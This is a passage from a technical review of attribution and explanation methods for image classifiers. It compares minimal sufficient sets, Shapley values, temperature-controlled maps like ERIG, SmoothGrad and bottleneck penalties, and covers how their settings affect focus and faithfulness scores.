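| Confidence, head hidden | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley values (head, body, grass) | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |
| Minimal sets at P = 0.9 | {head} and {body} | {head, body} |
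| Loss from hiding only the head, body or grass | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 |

The two classifiers have identical Shapley heatmaps, but a fence in front of the dog's head would ruin the prediction of only one of them. The minimal sets distinguish the two classifiers. But someone who sees only {head} for the "either" classifier would wrongly expect the fence to matter, and would not know that the classifier also uses the body and the grass. Hiding one patch at a time is also misleading, because only the grass would appear important for this classifier.

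Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, argue that Shapley values and minimal sets are both correct answers to different questions. One of their invented models, whose workings are fully known, returns 0.7 if a film review contains "nice" and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For a review with both words, the only minimal set is {"nice"}, while the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". The minimal set omits "good" because it is redundant when "nice" is present, but "good" still has a Shapley value because the model would use it if "nice" were missing.

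Another of their models adds up a reviewer's verdicts on a beer. An amazing appearance counts 1, a good smell 0.6 and a bad taste −0.6, for a total of 1. Appearance alone also gives 1, so the minimal set leaves out smell and taste, even though the model uses both. The Shapley values include everything but obscure the fact that smell and taste cancel out. The word "smell" gets 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats the three aspects alike.

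Minimal sets also omit evidence against the predicted class. If a set reaches the threshold with a patch that lowers the confidence, it would still reach the threshold without that patch, so it is not minimal. For example, if one corner of the photograph looks like a cat and lowers the confidence in "dog", no minimal set for "dog" will contain that corner.

The choice of P can determine whether weak evidence appears in the minimal sets. At P = 0.95 the minimal sets of the "either" classifier are {head, grass} and {body, grass}, so the grass goes from being in none of the sets to all of them. At P = 0.1 the grass is a minimal set by itself. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object to such thresholds because, with a low enough P, any combination of patches is sufficient, even one that the classifier would label as something else. They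 instead require the top class to stay the same. This avoids choosing P, but they concede that the confidence can then be very low.

A stricter definition includes the redundant evidence. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes "complete" explanations, which are minimal sets that are both sufficient and necessary. If we call a set necessary when hiding it takes the confidence below the threshold, the complete set for the "either" classifier at P = 0.9 is {head, body}, which still omits the grass.

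### How beam search finds the sets

Shitole and colleagues divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid. Even these 49 patches have about 8.2 billion subsets of exactly ten, too many to test. They used beam search, which keeps only a few promising combinations at each step and takes an ordinary attribution map as its guide:

1. Take the w highest-ranked patches of the map as w sets of one patch each. The number w is the width of the beam.
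2. Extend each set in 15 ways, by adding in turn each of the 15 highest-ranked patches that it does not yet contain.
3. Run the classifier on every extended set, with the rest of the image set to zero or heavily blurred.
4. Keep the w sets with the highest confidence and return to step 2, until the sets reach the threshold.

For the "either" classifier with P = 0.95, a beam search of width 2 might start from {head} and {body}, which both score 0.9. Adding one patch gives {head, body}, which still scores 0.9, and {head, grass} and {body, grass}, which both score 1.0. The search keeps the two sets that score 1.0, and both pass. A beam of width 1 would have found only one of them. The search can also miss sets in areas that the guiding map ranks low, so an image may have more minimal sets than the search returns.

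Shitole and colleagues ran the search on VGGNet, a convolutional network, with photographs from ImageNet. About 80 per cent of the images had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, at most about 20 per cent of the image area. When Grad-CAM or I-GOS, a method that optimises a mask, chose the patches, only about half of the images did. The paper reports 50,000 images, but *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the same group's review of its own work, reports 5,000.

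The review confirms the 80 per cent and adds that about 30 per cent of images have more than one minimal set if two sets may share one patch. Shitole and colleagues also report an average of about five such sets per image, but this is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which the widest search found exactly one set for 59 per cent of images. The share of images with more than one set is therefore a safer figure than the average.

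The group had come across redundant evidence before searching for it. In some photographs, a small patch was enough for a confident classification, yet removing that patch did not lower the confidence. The same is true of the head for the "either" classifier.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

How much a single set leaves out also depends on the network. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, searched 5,000 ImageNet photographs for minimal sets. They then deleted patches from each set one at a time and counted the subsets that kept at least half of the full image's confidence. These are some of their averages per image:

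| Network | Kind | Minimal sets | Patches per set | Subsets with half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older convolutional | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Convolutional, newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with ideas from transformers | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
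| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer taught by a convolutional network | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if any of several small sets of patches gives it a confident answer, and compositional if it builds confidence from many patches, so that losing a few reduces its confidence only a little. The ordinary convolutional networks and the distilled transformers were more disjunctive, and the other transformers were more compositional. ConvNeXt had small sets like the more disjunctive networks and many usable subsets like the more compositional ones.

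If a network is disjunctive, a concentrated map of one minimal set leaves out the alternative sets. For a compositional network, the set's sharp edge is misleading, because many patches inside it could be removed with little effect on the output, and patches just outside it probably contribute a little too.

Part of the difference in the last column is arithmetic, since a set of eight patches has 256 subsets and a set of six has only 64. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem in one comparison, between two versions of ConvNeXt that differed only in normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. Both versions had 9.31 minimal sets per image, with about 6.5 patches in each set. The version with layer normalisation, which rescales across all channels, had 3,090 subsets that kept half the confidence, while the version with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately,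 had 673. Networks with minimal sets of the same size can therefore differ greatly in how well they keep their confidence when patches are removed from a set. Jiang and colleagues did not expect normalisation to matter so much, and they leave open which behaviour is better.

### Sufficient pixels that people cannot recognise

When researchers search over single pixels, they find much smaller and stranger sets. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They masked the pixels that mattered least to a network's confidence until only 5 per cent remained, about 50 per picture. A ResNet18 classified 94.76 per cent of these masked images correctly, against 95.17 per cent of the full images. With a random 5 per cent of the pixels, it was right 10 per cent of the time, which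 is chance.

Four people tried the same task on 100 pictures. When shown only 5 per cent of the pixels, they were right 19.2 per cent of the time, whereas people reach roughly 94 per cent on full images. Carter and colleagues call the networks' behaviour overinterpretation, because they find strong evidence for a class where people see nothing meaningful.

On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed about 9 per cent of the image on average to reach 90 per cent confidence, and those pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza they lay along the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

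Carter and colleagues conclude that a faithful method should output such nonsensical sets when a network relies on them, and that a method biased towards what people expect to see can mislead its users. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that asking people cannot settle which map is faithful. It does not follow that the network relies on exactly those pixels when it sees the whole photograph, and some of their own results speak against that:

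- The remnants chosen for one ResNet18 meant little to other networks, which classified only 26 to 29 per cent of them correctly. One of these was a second ResNet18 trained in the same way.
- Two search algorithms found sets in different places. A cluster of pixels along the bottom edge, for one network, came from the way the search broke ties.

Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the remnants to show that the patterns are real signals in the data. A ResNet18 trained this way reached 94.96 per cent accuracy on the remnants of test images. However, the original network's predicted class had guided the choice of pixels, so their positions alone might reveal the class. Jiang and colleagues use only coarse grids because very fine masks can act as adversarial perturbations, which change a network's output without showing how it handles ordinary images.

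Kelly and colleagues computed pixel sets for 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their tool estimates how much each pixel is causally responsible for the class, then adds pixels in order of responsibility. The average set ranged from 5 per cent of the image for one of the ConvNext networks to 25 per cent for one of the Inception networks. For Inception v3 it was 24 per cent, far more than the 9 per cent that Carter and colleagues found, even though Kelly and colleagues required only the same top class, not high confidence. The two studies also used different photographs, but the gap suggests that the size of a "smallest" set depends heavily on the search that finds it.

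The two studies also disagree about how set size relates to misclassification. Carter and colleagues found that correctly classified CIFAR-10 images had larger sets than misclassified ones, and they took small sets as a warning sign. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite for all 15 of their networks. They mostly avoid calling their sets explanations because many are so small that they doubt a person could learn much from them.

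### What stands in for the hidden patches

A set is sufficient only relative to what replaces the rest of the image. The strictest approach is to demand that the decision stays the same whatever the hidden features are. Logical explanations do this, but they often need many features. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, average over likely replacements instead. If z is the visible part and m a possible filling for the rest, the expected prediction is

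EP(z) = E[f(z, m)], with m drawn from a model of the data given z

The beam search searches for the set of at most k features with the highest expected prediction (EP), and breaks ties by choosing the more probable set. The probability that the decision stays the same is greater than (EP − T)/(U − T), where T is the decision threshold and U is the highest prediction possible with z fixed, so a higher EP gives a stronger guarantee. With EP = 0.8, T = 0.5 and U = 1, that probability is above 0.6.

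Relaxing the guarantee slightly makes the explanations much shorter. On census records with 11 features, logical explanations needed 4.3 features on average, but two were enough to keep the decision with a probability of 0.95. On handwritten 3s and 5s, the method found sets of ten pixels that kept the decision with a probability of about 0.99. Some of these pixels were black, where the other digit would have had a stroke, and a map that highlighted only the ink would have missed this evidence. The classifiers were decision forests, for which the average is feasible to compute. It is harder to compute for large networks.

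Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, learn a mask for each image by gradient descent. Their method, SEAMS, gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 and minimises

E[‖g(A(x̃)) − g(x)‖²] + λα

Here x̃ is a composite that keeps the photograph where the mask is high and mixes in blurred and distorted copies of it elsewhere. A is a random change such as a crop or rotation, and g is whichever output the mask has to preserve. The budget α limits how much of the picture can stay, and λ sets the penalty for a larger budget. The masks end up nearly black and white, though no rule forces them to.

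In a test of sufficiency that kept only the top 10 per cent of pixels ranked by SEAMS and filled in the rest from their surroundings, one vision transformer still gave the right class an average probability of 74.2 per cent. The best of nine other methods reached 56.4 per cent. This lead is unsurprising because SEAMS optimises for something close to this test. Longer optimisation makes the masks sparser, and so the maps more concentrated, but it lowered the score from 79.6 per cent after 50 steps to 73.1 after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a sparser mask ranks fewer pixels, while the test always keeps the same number.

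The shape of the mask also depends on g. A mask that had to preserve only the class probability concentrated on the most discriminative evidence, while one that had to preserve the network's internal description of every patch spread over the object. Both masks are sufficient for the same image and network, so the extent of the smallest sufficient region depends on what the mask has to preserve.

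Masks for a transformer and a convolutional network hardly overlapped, with an intersection over union of 0.13, compared with about 0.6 for the same network with different random starts. This suggests that most of the difference between the two networks' masks comes from the networks themselves, though even one network can have more than one sufficient mask. Trędowicz and colleagues warn that the masks are not importance maps and are sufficient only together with the material that fills the gaps.

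### One set or several

In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) argue for showing a single minimal set. They say that methods that add up every unit's contribution produce cluttered maps, while a minimal set is easier to take in and contains only units needed for the prediction. They find the set with delta debugging, a technique programmers use to isolate the part of an input that crashes a program. It splits the units into groups, discards any group whose removal leaves the predicted class unchanged, and splits more finely when it can't discard a whole group. It stops when removing any single remaining unit would change the class.

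On 1,000 chest X-rays, their maps improved overlap with radiologist-marked regions by 45 per cent over the strongest competitor. They also did best in 15 of 18 faithfulness comparisons.

But a unit is needed only within the particular set that the search returns. For the "either" classifier, delta debugging would return {head} or {body}, yet removing either one alone from the photograph would not change the classification. "Minimal" also refers to the network's internal units, which in a convolutional network are whole grids of activations, so a few units may still highlight a large area. In a transformer, the method hides patches only before the last block and always keeps a summary token. By that stage the token contains information from the whole image, and the remaining patches are sufficient only in combination with it.

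When evidence is redundant, an obvious remedy is to show several sets, as Shitole and colleagues do with structured attention graphs. They select three minimal sets that overlap as little as possible and put them at the top of a graph. Below each set are copies with one patch removed, then two, and so on, each with the classifier's confidence. Branches stop once the confidence drops below 40 per cent. A reader can see that different sets are sufficient and how much the confidence falls as each patch is removed.

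Sixty engineering students were divided at random into three groups, which used the graphs, Grad-CAM heatmaps or I-GOS heatmaps. Each student answered ten questions, first without an explanation and then with one. Each question showed a photograph and two versions of it with different parts hidden, and students chose which version they thought the classifier would more confidently assign to the original class. With explanations, the graph group averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS, 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5 expected from guessing. Students with graphs were also less confident when they were wrong than when they were right, while the heatmap groups were about equally confident either way.

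The difference is large, but the graphs had advantages besides showing more than one set. They displayed the confidence for partly hidden images, which is very close to what the questions asked. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the related parts of the graph. Shitole and colleagues recruited 40 more students to separate these effects. When students could not click, scores fell significantly but stayed above those with heatmaps. When students could click but saw only the minimal sets, without the graph below them, scores were also significantly lower than with the full version. Showing several minimal sets therefore accounts for only part of the gain.

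*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that students also spent 70 per cent longer with the graphs than with heatmaps. An earlier version without the interactive highlighting took even longer and did not improve performance. According to the review, the test used images with multiple explanations, on which a single heatmap is weakest.

In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) collect minimal sets from many photographs of one class and translate the image regions into part names by matching them with a few labelled pictures. A greedy algorithm then picks a short list of rules, such as {head, wing, beak}, that together cover as many photographs as possible.

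The list of rules can recover alternatives that a single set leaves out, but it loses others because each photograph counts only towards the first rule that fits it, even if it has three minimal sets. Rathore and Tadepalli also tried rules about how parts are positioned. They removed every relation involving the background from these rules because they thought such relations offered no meaningful insight. The rules then covered fewer photographs, which suggests that some minimal sets had included the background.

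Showing every minimal set at P = 0.9 would still leave the grass out of the "either" classifier's explanation. The Shapley map includes the grass, but cannot show whether the classifier needs both the head and the body. Camburu and colleagues suggest giving people both kinds of explanation, but leave it to future user studies to measure how much that helps.

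## How temperature and similar settings move a map between the two forms

The size of a minimal set depends partly on the threshold P, and ordinary heatmaps depend on similar choices, such as a temperature, a noise level or the weight of a penalty. Researchers often try several values and keep the one that scores best. Two heatmaps of the same decision can therefore differ in focus only because they were made with different settings.

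### Where a setting acts

Applying temperature to a finished map does not change the order of the patches, as with the sharpened bird map. Display settings change only how the map looks, not its stored values. Suppose a program draws the dog map at T = 0.5 and shows every weight of 0.117 or more at full brightness. The head (0.865) and the body (0.117) then look equally bright, and the tail rises from 2 to 14 per cent of full brightness, so the map looks more spread. This clipping also ties the head and the body, so even a metric that uses only the order of the patches may change if someone computes it on the clipped values.

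Colouring a map by rank hides the effect of temperature. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) coloured each patch of a photograph by the percentile rank of its score and left the middle ranks white. On this scale, the dog maps at T = 0.5 and T = 4 would look identical.

A temperature inside the attribution method, as in Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), can change the order too. ERIG builds on Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel's value at every step from a baseline, usually a black image, to the real image, and adds up the products. Myana and colleagues describe a whole family of such methods with one formula:

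φ_i = Σ_k w_i(k) · δf(k)

Here δf(k) is the change in the classifier's output at step k, and w_i(k) is the share of that change credited to pixel i. In Integrated Gradients, the share is roughly proportional to the gradient g_i. In Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), an earlier method for reducing noise, it is proportional to g_i². ERIG computes the share by applying a softmax to g_i²/T.

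Suppose the path to the dog photograph has two steps, and we track only the head and the body. At the first step, the output rises by 0.3, and the squared gradient is 9 for the head and 0 for the body. At the second step, the output rises by 0.5, and the squared gradient is 0 for the head and 1 for the body.

| Temperature | Head | Body |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

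At T = 0.1 the patch with the steeper gradient receives the whole rise at each step. The body ranks first because it receives the larger rise. At T = 3 each patch's share also depends on how much steeper the gradient is. The head still receives 95 per cent of the first rise, but the body receives only 58 per cent of the second, so the head ranks first.

### Where the softmax comes from

Myana and colleagues derive the softmax from a principle. At each step they look for the most even shares that still favour the pixels to which the output is sensitive:

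maximise −Σ_i w_i ln w_i, subject to Σ_i w_i = 1 and Σ_i w_i g_i² ≥ γ

The objective is to maximise the entropy of the shares while keeping the average sensitivity at or above γ. The squared gradient measures sensitivity because a small random change to pixel i, with variance s², gives the output a variance of about g_i² s².

To solve the problem, we give the two constraints the multipliers α and λ and set the derivative with respect to each w_i to zero. The result is ln w_i = (α − 1) + λg_i², so each share is proportional to exp(λg_i²). Dividing by the total and writing T for 1/λ gives

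w_i = exp(g_i²/T) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/T)

If even shares already satisfy the constraint, λ is zero and the shares stay even. A higher γ requires a larger λ and therefore a lower temperature. One could choose γ and solve for T at every step, but Myana and colleagues use one temperature for the whole path, so the sensitivity requirement varies from step to step.

The derivation justifies the form of the weights but does not determine the temperature. The value of T also depends on the scale of the output. Doubling the output quadruples the squared gradients, so T has to rise from 3 to 12 to give the same shares. A temperature of 3 can therefore produce strong concentration in one network and almost none in another.

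A second piece of mathematics concerns stability. If a small perturbation η is added to the image, the map changes for two reasons: the output rises differently along the path, and the shares change. Let L_f be the largest possible length of the gradient, L_g the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, and D the distance from the baseline to the image. Ignoring terms of order ‖η‖², Myana and colleagues prove that

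change due to the output ≤ (L_f + ½L_g D)‖η‖

change due to the shares ≤ L_f² L_g D‖η‖/(2T)

The second bound holds because softmax weights change by at most 1/(2T) times the change in the scores fed into the softmax. At a fraction t of the way along the path, the squared gradients change by at most about 2L_f L_g t‖η‖, so the shares change by at most about L_f L_g t‖η‖/T. Multiplying this by L_f D, the fastest the output can rise, and integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives the bound. Doubling the temperature halves this bound and does not change the first.

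These are upper bounds, and computing L_f and L_g exactly is usually infeasible for deep networks, so the theorem cannot identify the best temperature. It also does not imply that a high temperature is desirable in itself. As T grows without limit, the second bound falls to zero because every pixel gets the same share, and the map no longer shows where the evidence is.

### What the temperature sweep found

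Myana and colleagues therefore chose the temperature, T, by testing values from 0.001 to 1,000 on a convolutional network (ResNet101) and two transformers (ViT-Base and EVA-02). Fidelity scores such as insertion and deletion, and localisation scores such as overlap with the object, were best near T = 3. At low temperatures, a few pixels with steep and possibly noisy gradients took most of the weight, and the map missed broader evidence. At high temperatures, useful and useless pixels got nearly the same weight.

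Stability followed a different pattern. At settings below 3, small random changes to the image altered the maps considerably. Above 3, the changes in the maps dropped sharply and then levelled off, while a measure of smoothness kept improving as the setting increased.

The smoothness score is minus the base-10 logarithm of the estimated noise variance in a map. Dividing every value in a map by ten therefore raises the score by 2, although the rescaled heatmap looks the same. Two of the three stability measures also depend on the map's scale. On ViT-Base at T = 3, the largest absolute change in the map was about 31 times smaller for ERIG than for IDGI. The third measure divides by the size of the map and of the perturbation, and it showed only about a threefold advantage for ERIG. ERIG was still the most stable of the six methods tested on ViT-Base, but the largest figures exaggerate the difference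 a viewer would see.

The researchers also tried a temperature that fell steadily along the path, from 10¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰. Deletion scores worsened by 0.20 to 0.35 on all six networks in this test, although the insertion score on ResNet101 improved from 0.489 to 0.535.

In this study, "optimal" means that T = 3 gave the best compromise between automatic scores for the networks in the sweep. Nobody rated the maps, so the result does not show that people find them clearer or more useful than those at T = 0.3 or T = 30.

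### Nearly equal insertion, very different overlap

These are the results at T = 3 for ViT-Base. SmoothGrad, another method in the comparison, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.

| Measure | Integrated Gradients | IDGI | ERIG | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (high is good) | 0.5354 | 0.6917 | 0.6930 | 0.3674 |
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.6485 | 0.4942 | 0.4902 | 0.7975 |
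| Overlap with the object (IoU) | 0.0537 | 0.0073 | 0.1203 | 0.1150 |
| Pixels labelled correctly | 0.6940 | 0.6959 | 0.7054 | 0.7113 |
| Gini index | 0.7004 | 0.9296 | 0.8412 | 0.6483 |

ERIG and IDGI rank pixels about equally well according to the insertion and deletion tests, but ERIG's overlap score is 16 times higher because that score depends on the pixels' values as well as their order. Myana and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, cut it at 19 fixed thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and average the overlap of the resulting masks with the outlined object. IDGI gives a few isolated pixels very large values, so after rescaling, almost all the others fall below 0.05 and the masks are nearly empty.

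In a hypothetical map of an object that covers 1,000 pixels, one pixel has the value 100, the other 999 have the value 1, and the background is 0. After rescaling, the 999 pixels have the value 0.01 and fall below every threshold, so the average overlap is 0.001. If we take the fourth root of every value before rescaling, those pixels rise to 0.32 and pass six of the 19 thresholds. The average overlap then increases to 0.32, while the insertion score stays the same.

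The same score can reward a map with no information. The background fills about 70 per cent of these photographs, so IDGI's nearly empty masks still label 69.6 per cent of the pixels correctly. A map that was mid-grey except for one black and one white pixel would cover almost the whole photograph at about half of the thresholds and almost nothing at the rest. Its average overlap would be about 0.15, higher than any method's in the table.

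It is hard to determine how much of the gap between ERIG and IDGI comes from the thresholds, because the study has no comparison in which both maps keep the same number of pixels. Myana and colleagues also used a second benchmark, FunnyBirds, which consists of artificial birds with labelled parts. It adds up the attribution within each part and chooses the cut-off automatically. With a transformer, ERIG scored 0.961 and IDGI 0.928 for recovering a set of parts known to be enough for the class. When only the parts marked as important stayed visible, the prediction was preserved slightly more often with IDGI (94.1 per cent of cases) than with ERIG (93.3 per cent). The images and measures are different, but these small gaps make it likely that fixed thresholds account for much of the sixteenfold difference.

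Localisation can also be measured using only the ranking of pixels. For a box of n pixels drawn around an object, *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) measured the fraction of the n highest-ranked pixels that lay inside the box. Plain gradient maps of a ResNet-50 scored 0.259, not far above the 0.167 of random maps. But plain gradients scored highest when the measure was the share of total attribution inside the box, because a few extreme pixels dominated the sum. Extreme values therefore raised the gradient maps' score on this measure, although they lowered IDGI's score on a different localisation measure.

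Myana and colleagues also tested a variant of ERIG that multiplies each share by the sign of the pixel's gradient. On ViT-Base it raised overlap from 0.120 to 0.184 but lowered the insertion score from 0.693 to 0.412. They explain that gradients on the object tend to keep their sign along the path, while those on the background often flip and cancel out, even where the classifier responds to the background. The share of correctly labelled pixels also fell, from 0.705 to 0.513, which suggests that part of the gain in overlap came from larger masks. If the rescaling sets the most negative value to 0, a pixel with no attribution lands near the middle of the scale and raises overlap as the mid-grey map does.

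### Concentration and noise

In an appendix, Myana and colleagues compared their noise measure with five measures of concentration or compressibility, including entropy and the Gini index, for six attribution methods on six networks. The concentration measures produced different rankings. ERIG was the most concentrated method on every network by entropy, but IDGI was the most concentrated on five of the six by the Gini index.

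They attribute this to the different forms of the maps. IDGI has a few very high peaks and a noisy background, while ERIG has lower peaks and a less noisy background. The way the maps were displayed may also contribute, because they computed the entropy on a greyscale version of each map and the Gini index on a separate visualisation.

The noise measure correlated only moderately with entropy (rank correlation up to 0.66) and weakly with the Gini index (up to 0.38). Without ERIG, these correlations fell to at most 0.43 and 0.30. The noise measure correlated much more strongly with the two stability measures that depend on scale (0.91 to 0.93), partly because it also depends on scale.

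Unlike entropy and the Gini index, the noise measure compares neighbouring pixels, so it detects when a map's pixels have been shuffled into random speckle. Myana and colleagues conclude that concentration may be a by-product of removing noise but does not measure noise. They add that low noise alone does not make a map faithful.

### Noise levels, patch sizes and blur

SmoothGrad has two settings, the number of noisy copies n and the noise level σ. Its map is

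G = (1/n) Σ_m ∇f(x + ε_m)

where each ε_m is random noise with standard deviation σ. As n grows, G approaches the gradient of a smoothed classifier, whose output is the average of f over a neighbourhood of x. The noise level determines how wide this neighbourhood is. With little noise the map keeps the fine speckle of the plain gradient, and with more noise, evidence that changes from one nearby image to the next averages out. Changing σ therefore also changes the function that the map explains, while a larger n only reduces random error.

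Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how such choices affect seven attribution methods, using 1,735 photographs and four classifiers. They found SmoothGrad maps highly sensitive to the noise level. Averaging over more noisy copies of a photograph made the maps smoother, but also more like those of a different classifier. As the number of copies rose to 800, the maps of an ordinary ResNet became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradients of an adversarially trained ResNet. Bansal and colleagues warn that this resemblance can mislead users. Smoothing may also have uncovered evidence that both networks use but that speckle had hidden.

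Patch size has a similar effect on methods that cover up part of the image. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black 224 by 224 pixel image and slid a square patch across it. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels hid too little of it to lower the confidence noticeably, and the map stayed blank. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger patches produced a bright area bigger than the ball. No single patch size suits both cases, and in a real photograph the object's size is unknown.

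Changing a setting can even have opposite effects on the maps of two classifiers. The Meaningful Perturbation method searches for the smallest area that must be blurred to bring the class score close to zero. Increasing the blur radius made the maps for the ordinary ResNet noisier and sparser, but made those for the adversarially trained one smoother and more localised.

Localisation scores varied more with the settings than insertion and deletion scores did. When Bansal and colleagues changed the width of the sliding patch by one pixel, the heatmaps stayed almost identical, but the localisation error for the ordinary networks had a standard deviation of about 10 per cent of its mean. Much of the variation in single maps disappeared in averages over all the photographs, so a method with a stable average score can still give very different explanations of one photograph under different settings.

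### Penalties on information and spread

Schulz and colleagues used a penalty to limit how much of the image gets through the network. Their method, information-bottleneck attribution, replaces part of the signal R at an intermediate layer with random noise ε:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

The signal passes unchanged where λ is 1, and only noise remains where λ is 0. For each image, the method adjusts λ at every position to minimise the classification loss plus β times an estimate of the information that gets through. The heatmap shows this estimate in bits.

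A larger penalty β lets less information through, but this makes the map more selective only up to a point. Schulz and colleagues express β in units of 1/k, where k is the number of values in the layer. At 1,000/k and above, the method discards all the information, so the map is uniform and the probability of the correct class is zero.

The method is less sensitive to β when β is low. On ResNet-50, the share of top-ranked pixels inside the object's box was 0.606 at β = 1/k, 0.620 at 10/k and 0.574 at 100/k. A second score, which measures the gap between removing the least relevant tiles first and removing the most relevant first, was 0.573, 0.572 and 0.534 at the same values. The researchers tuned the method's settings on this second score, so the box score is the more independent check.

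If the estimate is zero for a region, the classifier does not need that region for its prediction, but it may still use it when no noise is added. In a photograph with several dogs, the method may discard the evidence from some of them, as a single minimal set does.

SAP-ViT, a transformer for medical images, has a penalty that acts earlier, while the classifier is being trained. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, designed it to give each patch a weight α_i and compute the score of class c as a sum over patches:

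score_c = b_c + Σ_i α_i (W_c · e_i)

Here e_i is the network's final description of patch i, and W_c and b_c are learned values for the class. Training minimises the classification loss plus a multiple of the weights' entropy. ERIG favours high entropy to suppress noise, while SAP-ViT lowers it so that the classifier relies on fewer patches.

By the last layer, each description also contains information from other patches, so a second module estimates which input patches the highest-weighted descriptions draw on. These estimates, rather than the weights, form the final heatmap.

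Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty to find out what it contributes, and compared the insertion score minus the deletion score:

| Images | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI | 0.333 ± 0.022 | −0.060 ± 0.058 |
| COVID chest X-ray | 0.228 ± 0.035 | 0.039 ± 0.113 |
| Pneumonia chest X-ray | 0.130 ± 0.024 | 0.054 ± 0.022 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.171 ± 0.012 | 0.103 ± 0.031 |

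The score fell on all four collections but turned negative only for the brain scans, where it was about one standard deviation below zero. Because the penalty is part of training, removing it also produces a different classifier. The comparison therefore shows that the penalty helps this design as a whole, but not that making the map of a fixed classifier sparser would make it more faithful.

On pneumonia X-rays, SAP-ViT scored 0.130, lower than Grad-CAM at 0.187 and LIME, a method that hides random groups of regions, at 0.248. This was despite Grad-CAM and LIME being applied to an ordinary transformer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that signs of pneumonia may be spread across the lungs, so a method that favors few patches misses some of them. In support, they report that texture is more evenly distributed in these X-rays than in the other three collections. But the COVID X-rays are almost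 as even, and SAP-ViT had the best score on those. Zhang and colleagues accept that the strength of the penalty involves a trade-off between concentration and coverage that depends on the data.

### Area limits and one ranking for every size

With extremal perturbations, the user sets how much of the image may stay visible, and the method searches for the mask of that size that keeps the class score highest. Increasing the visible area changes the map from concentrated to spread.

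The best small mask need not lie inside the best larger one. Suppose a classifier's confidence in "dog" is 0.6 with only the head visible, 0.4 with only the body and 0.3 with only the tail. With two patches visible, it is 0.8 for head and body, 0.7 for head and tail, and 0.85 for body and tail. The best single patch is the head, but the best pair is the body and tail, so no single ranking of the patches can produce both.

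Matryoshka attribution, named after Russian nesting dolls, looks for the single ranking that works best on average over many sizes. Arora and colleagues developed it mainly to find which internal parts of language models cause a given output, but it also works on image patches. Each patch i has a score s_i. At every training step the method draws a random budget k and computes a soft mask

m_i = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i + c_k)))

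where it chooses c_k so that the mask values add up to k. Three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get mask values of 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14 for a budget of one, and 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45 for a budget of two. The method mixes each patch with a replacement according to its mask value, runs the model, and adjusts the scores to bring the output closer to the target. Every mask comes from the same scores, so the order is the same for all budgets.

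The user no longer has to pick one size, but must decide how often to draw each. In the three-patch example, if we ignore the softness of the masks and draw both sizes equally often, the best ranking puts the head first and the body second, with an average confidence of 0.7. If pairs are drawn more than four times as often as single patches, putting the body first and the tail second is better. Arora and colleagues found a similar trade-off in language models. Drawing small budgets more often helped the method find small sets of components that preserved the model's behaviour, but somewhat lowered its main score, which gives more weight to large sets.

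Their only vision test used one photograph of a dog and a cat, divided into 196 patches. To replace a patch, they filled it with its average colour. Matryoshka attribution ranked the dog's face and paws highest and the cat's face and ears lowest, and the top 2 per cent of patches, about four, were enough for the model to predict the dog's breed. It also scored highest among the methods they tried, but the score measures how well the top patches preserve the output, and the method had been trained to preserve the output on that same photograph.

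## Whether focus goes with faithfulness when many methods are compared

Varying one setting, such as ERIG's temperature, shows how focus and fidelity scores change together within a single method. In larger studies that compare many methods, those with the most concentrated maps do not also score as the most faithful on photographs and other two-dimensional images, although focus and faithfulness go together more often for three-dimensional data.

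### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

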